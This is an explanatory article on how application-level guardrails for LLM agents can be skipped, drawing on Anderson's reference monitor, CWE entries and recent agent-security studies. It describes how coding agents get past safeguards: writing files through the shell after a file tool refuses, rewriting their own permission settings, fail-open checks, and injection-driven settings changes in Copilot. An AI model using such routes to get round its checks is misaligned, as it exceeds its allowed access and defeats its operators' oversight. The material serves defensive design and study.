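# Application-Level AI Guardrails That Can Be Skipped: Prompt Injection, Code Paths, Configuration and Enforcement Outside the Application

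## What is a guardrail that depends on its callers?

In software built on a large language model, a guardrail is a check that inspects the model's input, its output, or what it asks other software to do, and that can block or change any of these. Developers use guardrails to keep a chatbot off certain topics, strip personal data from answers, or stop an automated assistant from sending money to the wrong person. Many applications run these checks as ordinary code inside the application, where a check protects only the calls that the rest of the code sends through it. Even a good check gives no protection if other code reaches the same action by a different route, someone changes a setting, or the action does not wait for the check's result. A panel that advised the US Air Force on shared computers described a version of this problem in 1972, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from that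 period.

### From a request to an effect

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. The software around the model, which executes its choices and holds its settings, is the harness. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers, breaks the exchange between the two into five steps:

1. The application sends the model a prompt, together with a list of tools (functions that the model may ask for, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments).
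2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one of the functions and fills in the arguments.
3. The application's own code runs the function.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its final answer, or produces more tool calls, in which case the loop goes round again.

One of the guide's example tools issues a refund for a lost order. When a model "issues a refund", it writes a request in a few lines of structured text. A function in the application then has to read those lines and contact the payment system. The resulting refund is an effect, meaning a change outside the program that the program cannot undo on its own. An application can discard a bad sentence before anyone reads it, but it cannot recall money that has already reached a customer's card. To prevent a bad refund, a guardrail therefore has to act after the model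 writes the request and before the payment is made.

Developers attach checks at several points along this loop. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the options in the company's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents. An input guardrail examines the user's request before the main model runs. In the guide's example, a customer-support agent has a small second agent that checks whether the user is asking for help with maths homework and stops the run if so. An output guardrail examines the final answer before it leaves the system. A tool guardrail wraps a single function and examines the arguments going in or the result coming out; OpenAI's code example, "block_secrets", examines the arguments. With human approval, the run records the pending tool call instead of executing it, and resumes once a person or a policy has approved or rejected it.

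Input and output guardrails are poorly placed to check an action such as a refund. The customer's opening message may be polite and contain neither the order nor the amount that the model later settles on, and the final answer ("your refund is on its way") comes after the money has gone. Only a check on the tool call runs between the model's decision and the payment. Coverage is also limited. According to the guide, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails only on the function tools to which a developer has attached them. The guide recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

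### One refund check and four callers

For example, an online shop might have a support agent that can issue refunds. The shop runs a refund service, a small program that tells the payment provider to send money back to a customer. For each refund, a function in the application called `check_refund` checks that the order belongs to this customer, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the shop has not already refunded the order. If any check fails, the function refuses the refund.

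A caller is any piece of code that can trigger a model request or an effect. The refund service has four of them.

| Caller | What it does | Runs `check_refund`? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat handler | Runs the main support agent during a conversation | Yes |
| Sub-agent | A second agent, which takes over complaints about late deliveries | No |
| Retry worker | Sends a refund again after a network error | Yes |
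| Nightly batch job | Refunds the orders that the warehouse cancelled that day, with no model involved | Yes |

The sub-agent's developer forgot the check. In outline, the difference looks like this:

```
# chat handler
if check_refund(customer, order, amount):
    refund_service.pay(order, amount)

# sub-agent
refund_service.pay(order, amount)
```

The second fragment runs and people with late parcels get their refunds, so nothing looks broken. A test of `check_refund` also passes, because the function itself is correct.

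`check_refund` is a cooperative check, which means it works only if every caller chooses to use it. The alternative is mandatory enforcement, which applies whether or not the caller cooperates. Suppose the shop moved the same three tests, unchanged, into the refund service, so that `pay` refused any bad refund. The tests would then run even if the sub-agent's developer forgot about them.

However, checks inside the refund service bind only callers that have no other way to reach the payment provider. If the batch job holds its own copy of the provider's access key, it can bypass the service, and the check is again cooperative for that job. A check is therefore mandatory only for a particular set of callers, given what those callers can reach. OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool helps but can fall short, because the batch job makes no tool calls and a tool guardrail would never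 run for it.

Son (2026) makes a harsher version of the argument in *Governed MCP*, a preprint by an independent researcher. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard by which agents call external tools. Son argues that existing safety libraries are weak because they run in the same process as the agent and share its memory and privileges. The library runs only if the agent's code calls it, and code with equal privileges can alter the library or overwrite its answer. Better input validation inside the library does not help, because no boundary separates the library from the code it is supposed to restrain. Son instead proposes a gateway, a separate component through which tool calls must pass, placed in the kernel of an experimental operating system where the agent's code cannot write.

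How much of this applies to the shop depends on what the agent can do, because Son assumes that the agent itself is the attacker. A support agent whose only tool is a refund function cannot edit the application around it, so a forgetful developer is the more immediate danger. A coding agent with command-line access is much closer to Son's assumption. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on three such agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found access checks in individual tools, where an operating system would apply them to the whole process. They attribute this to agent builders' assumption that the model is a cooperative component. Operating systems were designed on the opposite assumption, that a running program may be hostile.

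### Wrong verdicts, skipped checks and late verdicts

People say a guardrail "failed" or was "bypassed" in at least three different situations, so it helps to name each one.

A *wrong verdict* means that the check ran but gave the wrong result. Much of the criticism of guardrails is about wrong verdicts. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler, of the security consultancy NCC Group, called guardrails statistical measures that give no hard guarantee and told developers to expect attackers to get past every one of them. The talk's examples include guarded systems from which testers extracted administrator passwords. The objection is strong against a check that is itself a language model or a classifier. It has little force against `check_refund`, which compares two amounts and always gives the same answer for the same amounts.

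A *skipped check* is one that never ran, as in the sub-agent's case. Both statistical and exact checks can be skipped.

A *late verdict* means that the check ran but the action did not wait for it. The Agents SDK lets a developer run an input guardrail in blocking mode, where the main agent starts only after the check has passed, or in parallel, where both start together. OpenAI recommends parallel mode when low latency matters more than avoiding speculative work. This is reasonable for a chatbot that only writes text, because the application can discard the answer if the check fails. But an agent that can pay refunds may have paid one before the guardrail reports a problem. The log will then show both the correct verdict and the payment.

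Son's measurements show why parallel checks are attractive. The gateway's rule-based layers and audit record together take about 11 microseconds per call. The layer that uses a seven-billion-parameter language model to judge whether the call is dangerous takes 358 milliseconds. An agent that makes twenty tool calls in a row would spend about seven seconds waiting for these checks.

The three failures multiply. Let *p* be the share of improper refunds that arrive through callers which run the check, *w* the share of those for which the payment waits for the verdict, and *c* the share of improper refunds that the check correctly refuses when it runs. If *c* is about the same for every caller, the share of improper refunds that the shop actually stops is

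*p* × *w* × *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fuzzier version of the check catches 95% of improper refunds, every payment waits for the check, and 10% of improper refunds come through the sub-agent. The shop then stops 0.9 × 1 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of improper refunds. Replacing the check with one that catches 99% raises the total to 89.1%. Adding the missing line to the sub-agent instead raises it to 95%, and doing both raises it to 99%. These figures overstate the shop's protection because they treat *p* as fixed, when somebody who can choose which caller handles the request can push it towards zero.

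Benchmarks of guardrails usually measure *c*, but Son's preprint also reports on coverage. Son tested the gateway's verdicts on 101 prompts, 37 of them dangerous. The full gateway reached an F1 score of 0.789 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of dangerous calls caught; 1 is perfect), and the score fell to 0.357 without the language-model layer. To assess coverage, he listed 59 paths by which an agent could reach the system and tested where each one led. Six of them reach a protected resource without passing the gateway, and Son discloses these as unfinished work. In an earlier version of the preprint he had claimed 123 paths, all covered, but he withdrew that claim in the revision. Son is one developer testing his own system, so the scores deserve some caution. The correction is perhaps more instructive, because it shows that he overcounted coverage at the first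 attempt even though he had set out to build a gateway that nothing could avoid.

Any guardrail can give a wrong verdict, wherever it runs. A guardrail depends on its callers if the code that uses it can also cause skipped checks or late verdicts.

### Anderson's three criteria

In 1972, the Air Force needed a way for people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them wrote their own programs for it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to make this safe. The panel assumed the adversary was a malicious user with legitimate access, whom perimeter defenses would not stop.

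The central idea is the reference monitor. Every time a program refers to data, to a device or to another program, the monitor compares that reference with a list of what the user behind the program may do. The combination of hardware and software that does this work in a real machine is the "reference validation mechanism", and Anderson set three requirements for it:

- It "must be tamper proof". If someone can alter the mechanism, its answers are worthless.
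- It "must always be invoked".
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and one must be able to assure that those tests are complete. Otherwise nobody can know whether the mechanism works in all cases.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) requires that the check always be invoked, and its comment on this requirement is the most useful part for anyone with a refund service. Anderson wrote that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. He applied this rule to the operating system itself.

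He also applied the criteria to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran in a privileged state where the hardware suspended the memory check. So the machine did not always invoke its monitor. If GCOS III is itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson cited the number of successful break-ins.

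The shop is in much the same position. `check_refund` is short, and a reviewer could verify it over coffee. But the claim that matters to the shop is that no improper refund goes out, and to verify that claim the reviewer must read every piece of code that can call the refund service, including whatever a colleague adds next month. The security apparatus of a cooperative check is, in effect, the whole application. It includes the sub-agent, which contains a language model reading messages from strangers, and it is hard to see how anyone would show that such a component is tamper-proof or small enough to analyse. (Li and colleagues have since audited the defences of current agents by the same criteria.)

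Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes the system already knows who each user is, and that it leaves out physical security and the protection of communications. A reference monitor also works by comparing a request with a list of permissions. It can enforce that a refund does not exceed the purchase price, but this comparison doesn't establish whether the customer's story about the broken lamp is true. A monitor that used a language model to judge the story would get wrong verdicts, as any other caller would.

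### Complete mediation

Three years later, in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* of September 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One was complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." In the terms of the refund example, every path to an effect must go through the check.

The principle overlaps with Anderson's requirement of constant invocation, but Saltzer and Schroeder spelled out consequences that he left implicit. One is that the rule covers initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A retry worker is recovery code, and a nightly batch job is close to maintenance. A team can easily overlook both if it pictures "the application" as a customer typing into a chat window.

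They also held that complete mediation requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. Anderson's second volume had reported that on most machines a service function could not determine which program had called it, and so could not judge whether the request was valid. If the shop's four callers all use the same credential, the refund service has the same problem. It receives an order number and an amount, so it cannot apply a stricter limit to the sub-agent than to the batch job.

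Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards any proposal to save time by storing the result of an authority check, because the authority may change afterwards. Suppose the retry worker reuses the chat handler's hour-old approval of a refund instead of checking again. If the batch job has refunded the same order in the meantime, the customer is paid twice, even though each refund was approved at some point.

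Two other principles on their list explain why nobody noticed the sub-agent. In arguing for small and simple mechanisms, they observed that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because normal users do not try them. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should grant access only on explicit permission. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which people quickly report. A mistake in a system that allows everything it has not excluded tends to grant access, which draws no complaints. Engineers now say that the first system fails closed and the second fails open. The shop's refund service fails open because it pays any refund that arrives, with or without a verdict. If it had required proof of a successful check, the sub-agent's first refund would have been refused, and its developer would soon have found the missing line.

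Cooperative checks are still useful. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that mechanisms a user can deliberately bypass are often essential for preventing accidents, since careful design can make an accidental bypass as unlikely as one wishes. They would not rely on such a mechanism against a systematic attack by another user. Similarly, `check_refund` will catch the main agent when it mistypes an amount, but it does not protect against a customer who has noticed that complaints about late deliveries always get paid.

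## Which code paths reach an action without passing the check?

The shop's sub-agent skipped `check_refund` because a developer forgot a line of code. A reviewer who looked only for forgotten lines would miss other cases. A path can also skip the check because of a library import, a spare tool, a handover between agents, a retry, or a hastily written error handler.

Security engineers catalogued most of these flaws before anyone built agents. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of numbered types of software weakness maintained by the MITRE Corporation, has four entries relevant to guardrails.

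| Entry | Name | What it would look like in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWE-862 | Missing Authorization | `pay` sends money without checking whether the refund is allowed |
| CWE-424 | Improper Protection of Alternate Path | The chat handler's route to `pay` has a check, and the sub-agent's route has none |
| CWE-288 | Authentication Bypass Using an Alternate Path or Channel | The refund service demands a login at its normal address but not at a maintenance address |
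| CWE-636 | Not Failing Securely ("Failing Open") | `check_refund` crashes, and the error handler pays anyway |

CWE-862 and CWE-424 can describe the same bug. Under CWE-862, the fault is in the refund service, which pays without checking. Under CWE-424, it is in the sub-agent's unprotected route. The choice of entry affects where a team fixes the bug. CWE-288 fits guardrails least well because it concerns authentication, which establishes who is making a request, while a guardrail checks the request itself. It applies only if the alternate route also skips the login. None of the four entries covers a guardrail verdict that arrives late.

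### Direct calls to the function underneath

Many guardrail libraries work as wrappers. A developer imports the wrapped version of an agent and uses it as before, and the library checks the agent's inputs and outputs. The unwrapped version stays installed because the wrapper depends on it.

OpenAI publishes a library of this kind, separate from the guardrail feature of its Agents SDK. The library's `GuardrailAgent` sets up the developer's chosen checks automatically, and code can use it exactly like a regular agent, so a team can add checks by changing one name. If someone forgets to change the name in a file, or pastes in an older example, the code still creates a regular agent, which answers customers normally but without the checks.

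A team can also lose a check when it moves a workflow from one product to another, even if it keeps the same model and instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a built-in reviewer called Auto-review. OpenAI warns that applications built on its Agents SDK or its lower-level Responses API do not inherit Auto-review and must add review to their own harness.

An agent that can write code can create a direct call that skips the check. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) give the example of an agent that writes a small helper function to send e-mail, bypassing the e-mail tool to which its operator attached the rules. Code review could not have found that path beforehand, because the agent had not yet written it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. They call this an emerging concern because most agents that companies now run lack unrestricted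 code execution, which coding agents have by design.

A helper function of this kind could pay refunds only if it also had the payment provider's access key. According to Li and colleagues, coding agents keep credentials in configuration files and environment variables (named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts), and every program the agent starts inherits them. In their tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all three let one process read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user.

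### A second tool with the same power

A guardrail on one tool does not stop another tool from producing the same effect. The clearest example is a command shell, which can write files, open network connections and start programs, so it can do most of what a coding agent's narrower tools do. Rules on the shell itself also tend to be incomplete. Li and colleagues point out that a rule forbidding one deletion command does not prevent a short program in another language from performing the same deletion.

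In the paper's experiments, the three coding agents ran at fixed versions in fresh containers (isolated environments) with no route to the internet. All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and ran headless, meaning that the task came from the command line and no one was present to answer prompts. Each product has several permission modes, which the paper groups as default, edits (roughly, file edits go ahead without a prompt) and bypass (the product's approval prompts are off).

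The team used two main types of run. In scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows whether the harness stops an action regardless of what a model might choose to do. In real-model runs, the model chose its own actions, and the team repeated each test five times per product. They judged every result by the state of the container afterwards, because a tool's own report can be wrong. They counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action.

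| Test | Type of run | Permission mode | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a file outside the workspace with the file tool | Scripted | Bypass | Gemini CLI refuses; Claude Code and Codex CLI write the file |
| Write the same file through the shell | Scripted | Bypass | All three write the file |
| Write outside the workspace | Scripted | Default and edits | Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt hold |
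| Write outside the workspace, model's choice of tool | Real model, Gemini CLI | Not named with the result | File written through the shell in 5 of 5 runs |
| Fetch a page from an internal host with the fetch tool | Scripted | Not named with the result | Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the host; Codex CLI has no such tool |
| Fetch the same page through the shell | Scripted | Not named with the result | All three reach the host |
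| Fetch the page, model's choice of tool | Real model | Not named with the result | Codex CLI 5 of 5, Gemini CLI 1 of 5, Claude Code 0 of 5 |
| Sub-agent writes outside the workspace | Scripted, five runs per product and mode | All three | The sub-agent can write exactly when its parent can, in 45 of 45 runs |

The workspace is the folder the agent is supposed to stay in. Gemini CLI's file tool enforces that limit in its own code, even in bypass mode. In all five runs with a real model, the model still wrote a file outside the workspace through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. These runs probably used bypass mode, because the paper presents them as the practical counterpart to the scripted bypass result, but the reported results do not include the mode.

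Li and colleagues conclude that a shell removes the check in all three products, but their file results support this only for Gemini CLI. The shell results come from bypass mode, in which Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt are already off. In Gemini CLI, the file tool's check worked, but the agent could get around it through the shell. Someone who saw the file tool refuse would reasonably conclude that the agent could not leave its folder. Li and colleagues call such a protection "degraded" and rank this verdict as the most dangerous because the system appears protected.

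The network test has the same structure. The fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are asked to contact, but the shell does not. A company that relied on the fetch tool to keep an agent away from its internal servers would be protected only as long as the model used that tool instead of the shell.

The real-model network results are weak evidence of which product is safer. Claude Code scored zero because the model never tried to reach the host, although the scripted runs had shown that it could have done so through the shell. Since the model was the same throughout, Li and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from each product's system prompts and tool descriptions, and from the fact that Codex CLI has no fetch tool, which leaves the shell as the model's only option. They did not separate the effects of these factors.

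Five runs also leave a great deal of room for chance. The paper uses the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that are compatible with a small sample. When an event happens in all *n* of *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is

*n* / (*n* + 1.96²),

which for five runs gives 5 / 8.84, or 0.57. An agent that reaches the internal host in five out of five runs might therefore do so only 57% of the time in the long run. By the same method, zero out of five is compatible with a true rate of up to 43%, and one out of five with anything from about 4% to 62%. The team would have needed 73 successes in 73 runs to put the lower end at 95%. They accordingly claim only that no exception occurred in five runs. For a defender, however, even one success is informative, because it proves that the path exists. The scripted runs are deterministic, so repeating them adds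 little. Their limits are the particular versions and modes that the team tested.

Like a shell, a graphical interface can give an agent a second way to perform a guarded action. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that act on a phone or an office system through the graphical interface, an API (a direct programming interface) and tool calls, often all in one session. A guardrail on the mail API does not check an email that the agent sends by opening the mail app and pressing "send". The paper proposes a shared checkpoint just before an action takes effect. A hook on each channel intercepts the pending action, other code translates it into a common record of agent, target and content, and the system applies one set of rules to all the records.

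On 1,220 recorded cases from a public benchmark, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and intervened wrongly in 1.96% of safe ones. These figures measure *c*, the quality of the verdicts, not *p*, the share of actions that reach the check. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee covers only actions that pass through the channels they have fitted with hooks. Each new channel needs its own hook and translator, and until somebody writes them, an agent can use that channel to take the same actions without passing the check.

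### Sub-agents and handoffs

Agents can divide work in two ways. In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another, which takes over. Alternatively, a main agent stays in charge and calls other agents as tools. Both arrangements raise the question of whether the guardrails still apply when another agent does the work.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, most guardrails don't carry over when one agent hands a conversation to another. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Suppose the shop builds its support desk on the SDK, and the main agent hands late deliveries to a second agent. If a developer gives the second agent an input guardrail, it never runs in this workflow, because that agent is not the first in the chain. The main agent's output guardrail doesn't run either when the second agent writes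 the reply. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the reference page for the SDK's JavaScript version, explains that input guardrails are intended for what the user typed, which goes to the first agent.

Developers attach tool guardrails to the tool itself, so they run whenever any agent calls it. If both of the shop's agents use the same refund tool, its guardrails cover both. But if the late-delivery developer writes another refund tool, it has only the guardrails that this developer remembers to attach.

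According to the same reference page, developers cannot put these guardrails on tools hosted by OpenAI or on three local tools, which operate a computer's screen, run shell commands and apply patches to files. So a developer can put a tool guardrail on a function that classifies a line of text but not on the shell tool, which can do far more. For shell commands, OpenAI points developers to human approval instead. A later version of the reference page in Japanese, OpenAI's *ガードレール* ("Guardrails"), adds that tool guardrails do not apply to the handoff call. The SDK presents a handoff to the model much like a function but executes it by a separate route, so the shop could not use a tool guardrail to require an open complaint before the main agent transfers a customer to the late-delivery agent. The Japanese page also notes that the SDK's method for turning an agent into a tool does not yet expose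 the tool-guardrail options directly.

An input guardrail can also reject an input after the agent has already run tools because, according to the reference page, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent unless the developer changes a setting. The homework example in OpenAI's guide changes that setting, so developers who copy it get a blocking check, but a guardrail written from scratch runs in parallel by default.

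The coding agents raise a different problem, which is that sub-agents receive as much authority as their parents. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace in exactly those products and modes where its parent could. An agent confined by a sandbox therefore could not escape it by starting a sub-agent. But if a parent that may write anywhere starts a sub-agent to read one web page, the sub-agent may write anywhere too. The Agents SDK, a different kind of product, does not pass input guardrails from one agent to the next. An application that combined these two behaviors would give each new agent its parent's permissions without its parent's input guardrails.

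When a sub-agent finishes, the harness passes its report to the parent agent with a label naming the sender. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent write a false label into its own report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a format that kept the false label separate from the real one. In Codex CLI, the parent could not tell the two labels apart. This matters if the parent trusts some senders more than others, but the team did not test whether a false label changed what the parent did.

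Guardrails on every agent can still miss a violation that no agent commits alone. Chen and colleagues describe an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts the result into a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary, and a guardrail attached to the sales agent can detect only that a budget report is going to a customer. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point about a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share information about pending deals. In both cases the check depends on what another agent did earlier, and a guardrail attached to a single agent has no access to that information.

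### Retries and fallbacks

A retry worker repeats the step that failed. In the shop, that step is the payment, because the check had already succeeded when the network dropped. The natural way to write the worker is therefore to store the finished payment request and resend it without calling `check_refund`, though the shop's developer happened to avoid this. Fallback routes have a similar weakness. If the usual model provider is down and the application switches to another through a different client library, a guardrail wrapped around the usual client does not check the new calls. Such retry and fallback routes are both alternate paths in the sense of CWE-424.

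Li and colleagues' survey of what agents lack compared with operating systems includes idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. Without it, a retry can send a second e-mail or pay a second refund. This point rests on their analysis, not on an experiment. In the shop, the check for an earlier refund prevents a second payment unless the retry skips that check.

An agent can create a fallback that no developer wrote by trying another tool after a guardrail rejects its first call. When a tool guardrail in the Agents SDK detects a violation, it can either raise an error that ends the run or return a rejection message to the model, which then continues. OpenAI made the second behavior the default for tool violations in its separate Guardrails library, so that the agent can explain the problem to the user. But the model still has an unfinished task and may have other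 tools it can use to complete it. The four Gemini CLI runs in which the model turned to the shell after a refusal followed this pattern.

Claude Code has a mode in which another model reviews the agent's actions. When Li and colleagues tested this reviewer on benign actions, it refused a harmless operation on a test file, classifying it as irreversible destruction. The refusal message included a suggestion that the agent might try another tool. This was useful because the refusal was a mistake, but after a correct refusal the same suggestion would direct the agent to look for a path without a check. Ending the run after a refusal avoids this, but then every false alarm stops the agent's work. The choice depends on how often the check is wrong and whether the other tools have their own checks.

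### Error handlers that fail open

A check will eventually produce no verdict because the checking model times out, returns garbled text, or is unreachable. The surrounding code then needs a fallback, and CWE-636 covers fallbacks that are less secure than the available alternatives.

A program can fail open without an explicit decision by anyone. In OpenAI's homework example, one line turns the small agent's report into a decision:

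```
tripwireTriggered: result.finalOutput?.isMathHomework === true
```

The run stops if this comparison is true. The question mark lets JavaScript tolerate a missing value. If the small agent returns no output, the left-hand side becomes "undefined", which is not equal to true, so the run continues as if the agent had found no homework.

A missing answer hardly matters in a homework filter, but in a refund guardrail built on the same pattern, with a question such as "is this refund improper?", it would let the payment through. Reversing the question fixes this by applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the checking agent must report whether the refund is allowed, and the code stops the run unless the answer is true, a missing answer stops the payment.

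The version of the example on the SDK's reference page has a more obvious mistake. It compares with false instead of true, so it would stop every customer except those with homework. One ordinary test would expose this wrong verdict, but it would not reveal the missing-answer case, which appears only when the checking agent has failed.

Commercial products can fail closed, meaning they block an action when the check cannot be completed. Li and colleagues tested the model-based reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure: a malformed reply, an empty reply, an HTTP error, a dropped connection and no response for 100 seconds. Both products blocked the action in all five cases, but only after one to three minutes of retries. During an outage of the checking model, every reviewed action therefore waits for minutes and then fails. Son's gateway also fails closed, denying all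 tool calls when its language model is unavailable.

If the check is down for ten minutes, a company may reasonably prefer that a chatbot that only answers questions give unfiltered answers rather than none. Failing open is much harder to justify when the action is a refund, because the customer can wait ten minutes for the money and the shop cannot easily get it back. In its advice on agents for cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

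### Checks that share a process with the code they police

All the paths so far go around the check. Code can also follow the intended path and reach a check that no longer matches what its author wrote. Son's argument about safety libraries concerns this case and depends on what a process is.

A process is a running program together with its memory. The operating system stops one process from writing into another's memory, but the main program, the agent framework, the guardrail library and every other package they load run in the same process and can all read and write its memory. In languages such as Python, any of this code can change which function a name refers to while the program runs. Programmers routinely do this in tests, for example to replace the function that sends e-mail with a dummy so that nobody receives test messages. The same method could replace a guardrail with a function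 that approves everything.

Other code in the process can also change the guardrail's policy. If `check_refund` reads its maximum amount from a variable, that code can raise the amount. Son stresses that this requires no bug in the library. Digitally signing the policy would not help, because the code that checks the signature is in the same memory and can be replaced just as easily. According to Son, the same is true of safety layers written in JavaScript or Go.

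The argument applies only if someone can run code inside the process, which rules out the shop's customers and its support agent. It does apply when the harness runs model-written code in its own interpreter, because that code can access everything the guardrail can. A coding agent with a shell falls in between. Its commands run as separate processes, so they don't share the guardrail's memory, but they usually run under the same user account and can change any file that the user can change, including, in many installations, the library's own code. Third-party packages run inside the process whether or not the agent can write code, and a badly written one can overwrite a function by accident.

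Kaptein and colleagues also object that, even without tampering, an organisation cannot audit, update or enforce an embedded guardrail independently of the agent that contains it. If the shop has ten agents, each with its own copy of the refund rules, changing the refund limit takes ten releases, and both the old and new limits are in use until the last one is out. They therefore call embedded guardrails self-regulation rather than governance, but still recommend them as one layer among several.

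Li and colleagues rated common defences by Anderson's three criteria and judged checks in the harness more favourably. Rules written in the model's prompt failed all three criteria, because the model may not follow them and injected text can override them. They rated hooks, which are checks that the harness runs before each tool call, as non-bypassable, tamper-proof and partly verifiable. Son would presumably rate hooks lower when they run in the agent's own process.

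The two sides disagree mainly about what the agent is. Li and colleagues treat it as the model, which can only request tool calls, so the harness stands outside it. Son treats it as the whole process, including the harness. For a support agent with a single refund tool, Li and colleagues' view is accurate and the hook is a real barrier to the model. Once the agent has a shell, the paper's own findings make its high rating harder to defend. The paper acknowledges that an external check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers, as the file-write runs showed, and reports that in bypass mode all three coding agents could rewrite their own settings files.

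## How can configuration turn a check off?

Suppose the shop has fixed its sub-agent so that all four callers run `check_refund`. The function starts by reading a setting called `refund_checks`, which a developer added to make the payment code easier to test. If the value is "off", the function approves every refund. A reviewer reading the code will find the check on every path, but anyone who can change that value can turn the check off for all four callers.

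The danger of such a setting depends on who can write it and when the program reads it. An attacker needs administrator access if only administrators can write it. But when any contributor to a project can write the setting and the program reads it before asking the user anything, the check may already be off by the time the user makes a decision. Coding agents have many settings of this kind, and researchers have found serious flaws in how several products handle them.

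### Who can write each setting

| Setting | Who can usually write it | When the program usually reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | The product's developers | Whenever nobody has chosen another value |
| Per-request option | The code that makes the call, and sometimes the model | At every call |
| Environment variable | Whoever starts the program, or a project file that the program loads | At startup |
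| Permission mode | The user, on the command line or in a settings file | At the start of a session |
| List of pre-approved commands | The user, often by clicking "always allow" | Before each command |
| Project settings file | Anyone who can change the project, often including the agent | When the user opens the project, or after every change |

A default setting can leave a check off for everyone who hasn't changed it. According to the security guide for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the sandbox for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot can limit which files and networks Copilot's commands reach, but it allows outbound network traffic by default. A developer who turns on the sandbox to protect files may not realise that Copilot can still send data out.

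A per-request option changes the check for a single call. With an agent, the model fills in the arguments of each call, so it may be able to set the option as well. Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, had a flaw of this kind. It ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox that allowed writing in the command's working directory (the folder where the command starts), but the agent could choose that folder through a parameter. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a malicious agent could use this to write files outside the project and make later commands run without the sandbox. The notice rates the flaw critical and lists versions before 3.0 as affected. (CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list of specific flaws in specific products.)

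A list of pre-approved commands saves the user from repeatedly confirming the same harmless command. However, a command's effect also depends on environment variables, which the list does not cover. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-2918* (2026) describes a resulting flaw in Cursor versions before 2.3. Some commands built into the shell ran without the user's approval even though they were not on the list, and they could change environment variables that the listed commands relied on. A command that the user had approved could then do something quite different.

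### An agent that can write its own settings

A coding agent's job is to edit files, and its settings are usually ordinary files, so it may be able to change its own settings. Suppose the harness lets the agent edit project files without asking, and one of those files lists the commands that need approval. If the agent removes a command from that list and the harness reads the new version, the command will run without a prompt. Permission to edit files has then become permission to run commands, even though each step followed the rules in force at the time.

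*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that proposes a safer design for coding agents, states the principle that this loop violates: "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority."

Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents could rewrite their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode. Each result held in all five runs.

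The edits-mode result is probably more worrying. Actions other than file edits may still need approval in that mode, so an agent could widen its permissions immediately by changing its settings. An agent in bypass mode gains little from this within the session, although the changed file could widen its permissions in a later session that the user starts in a stricter mode.

However, Li and colleagues showed only that the file was writable, not that the product adopted the change. A harness could ignore permission settings from that file, ask the user before applying them, or read them only at the next start. The paper's table of mechanisms labels the result "self-escalation", which goes further than the experiment. The paper also reports that Codex CLI's model-based reviewer stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write. Again, write access alone does not show that changing the verdict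 would have any effect.

In GitHub Copilot, a changed setting took effect. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* briefly describes the flaw as a command injection in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that let an attacker execute code on the user's machine, and gives its severity as 7.8 out of 10. A summary by the security company Wiz, also titled *CVE-2025-53773*, traces the flaw to Copilot's ability to change a project's settings file without the user's approval and dates the disclosure to 12 August 2025.

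GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains how this could happen even though the user reviewed every edit. Copilot's editing tool saved each change to disk before showing it to the user and asking whether to keep or undo it. VS Code reloaded certain settings as soon as their file changed, so a new setting could take effect before the user answered, making the answer a late verdict in the terms used earlier.

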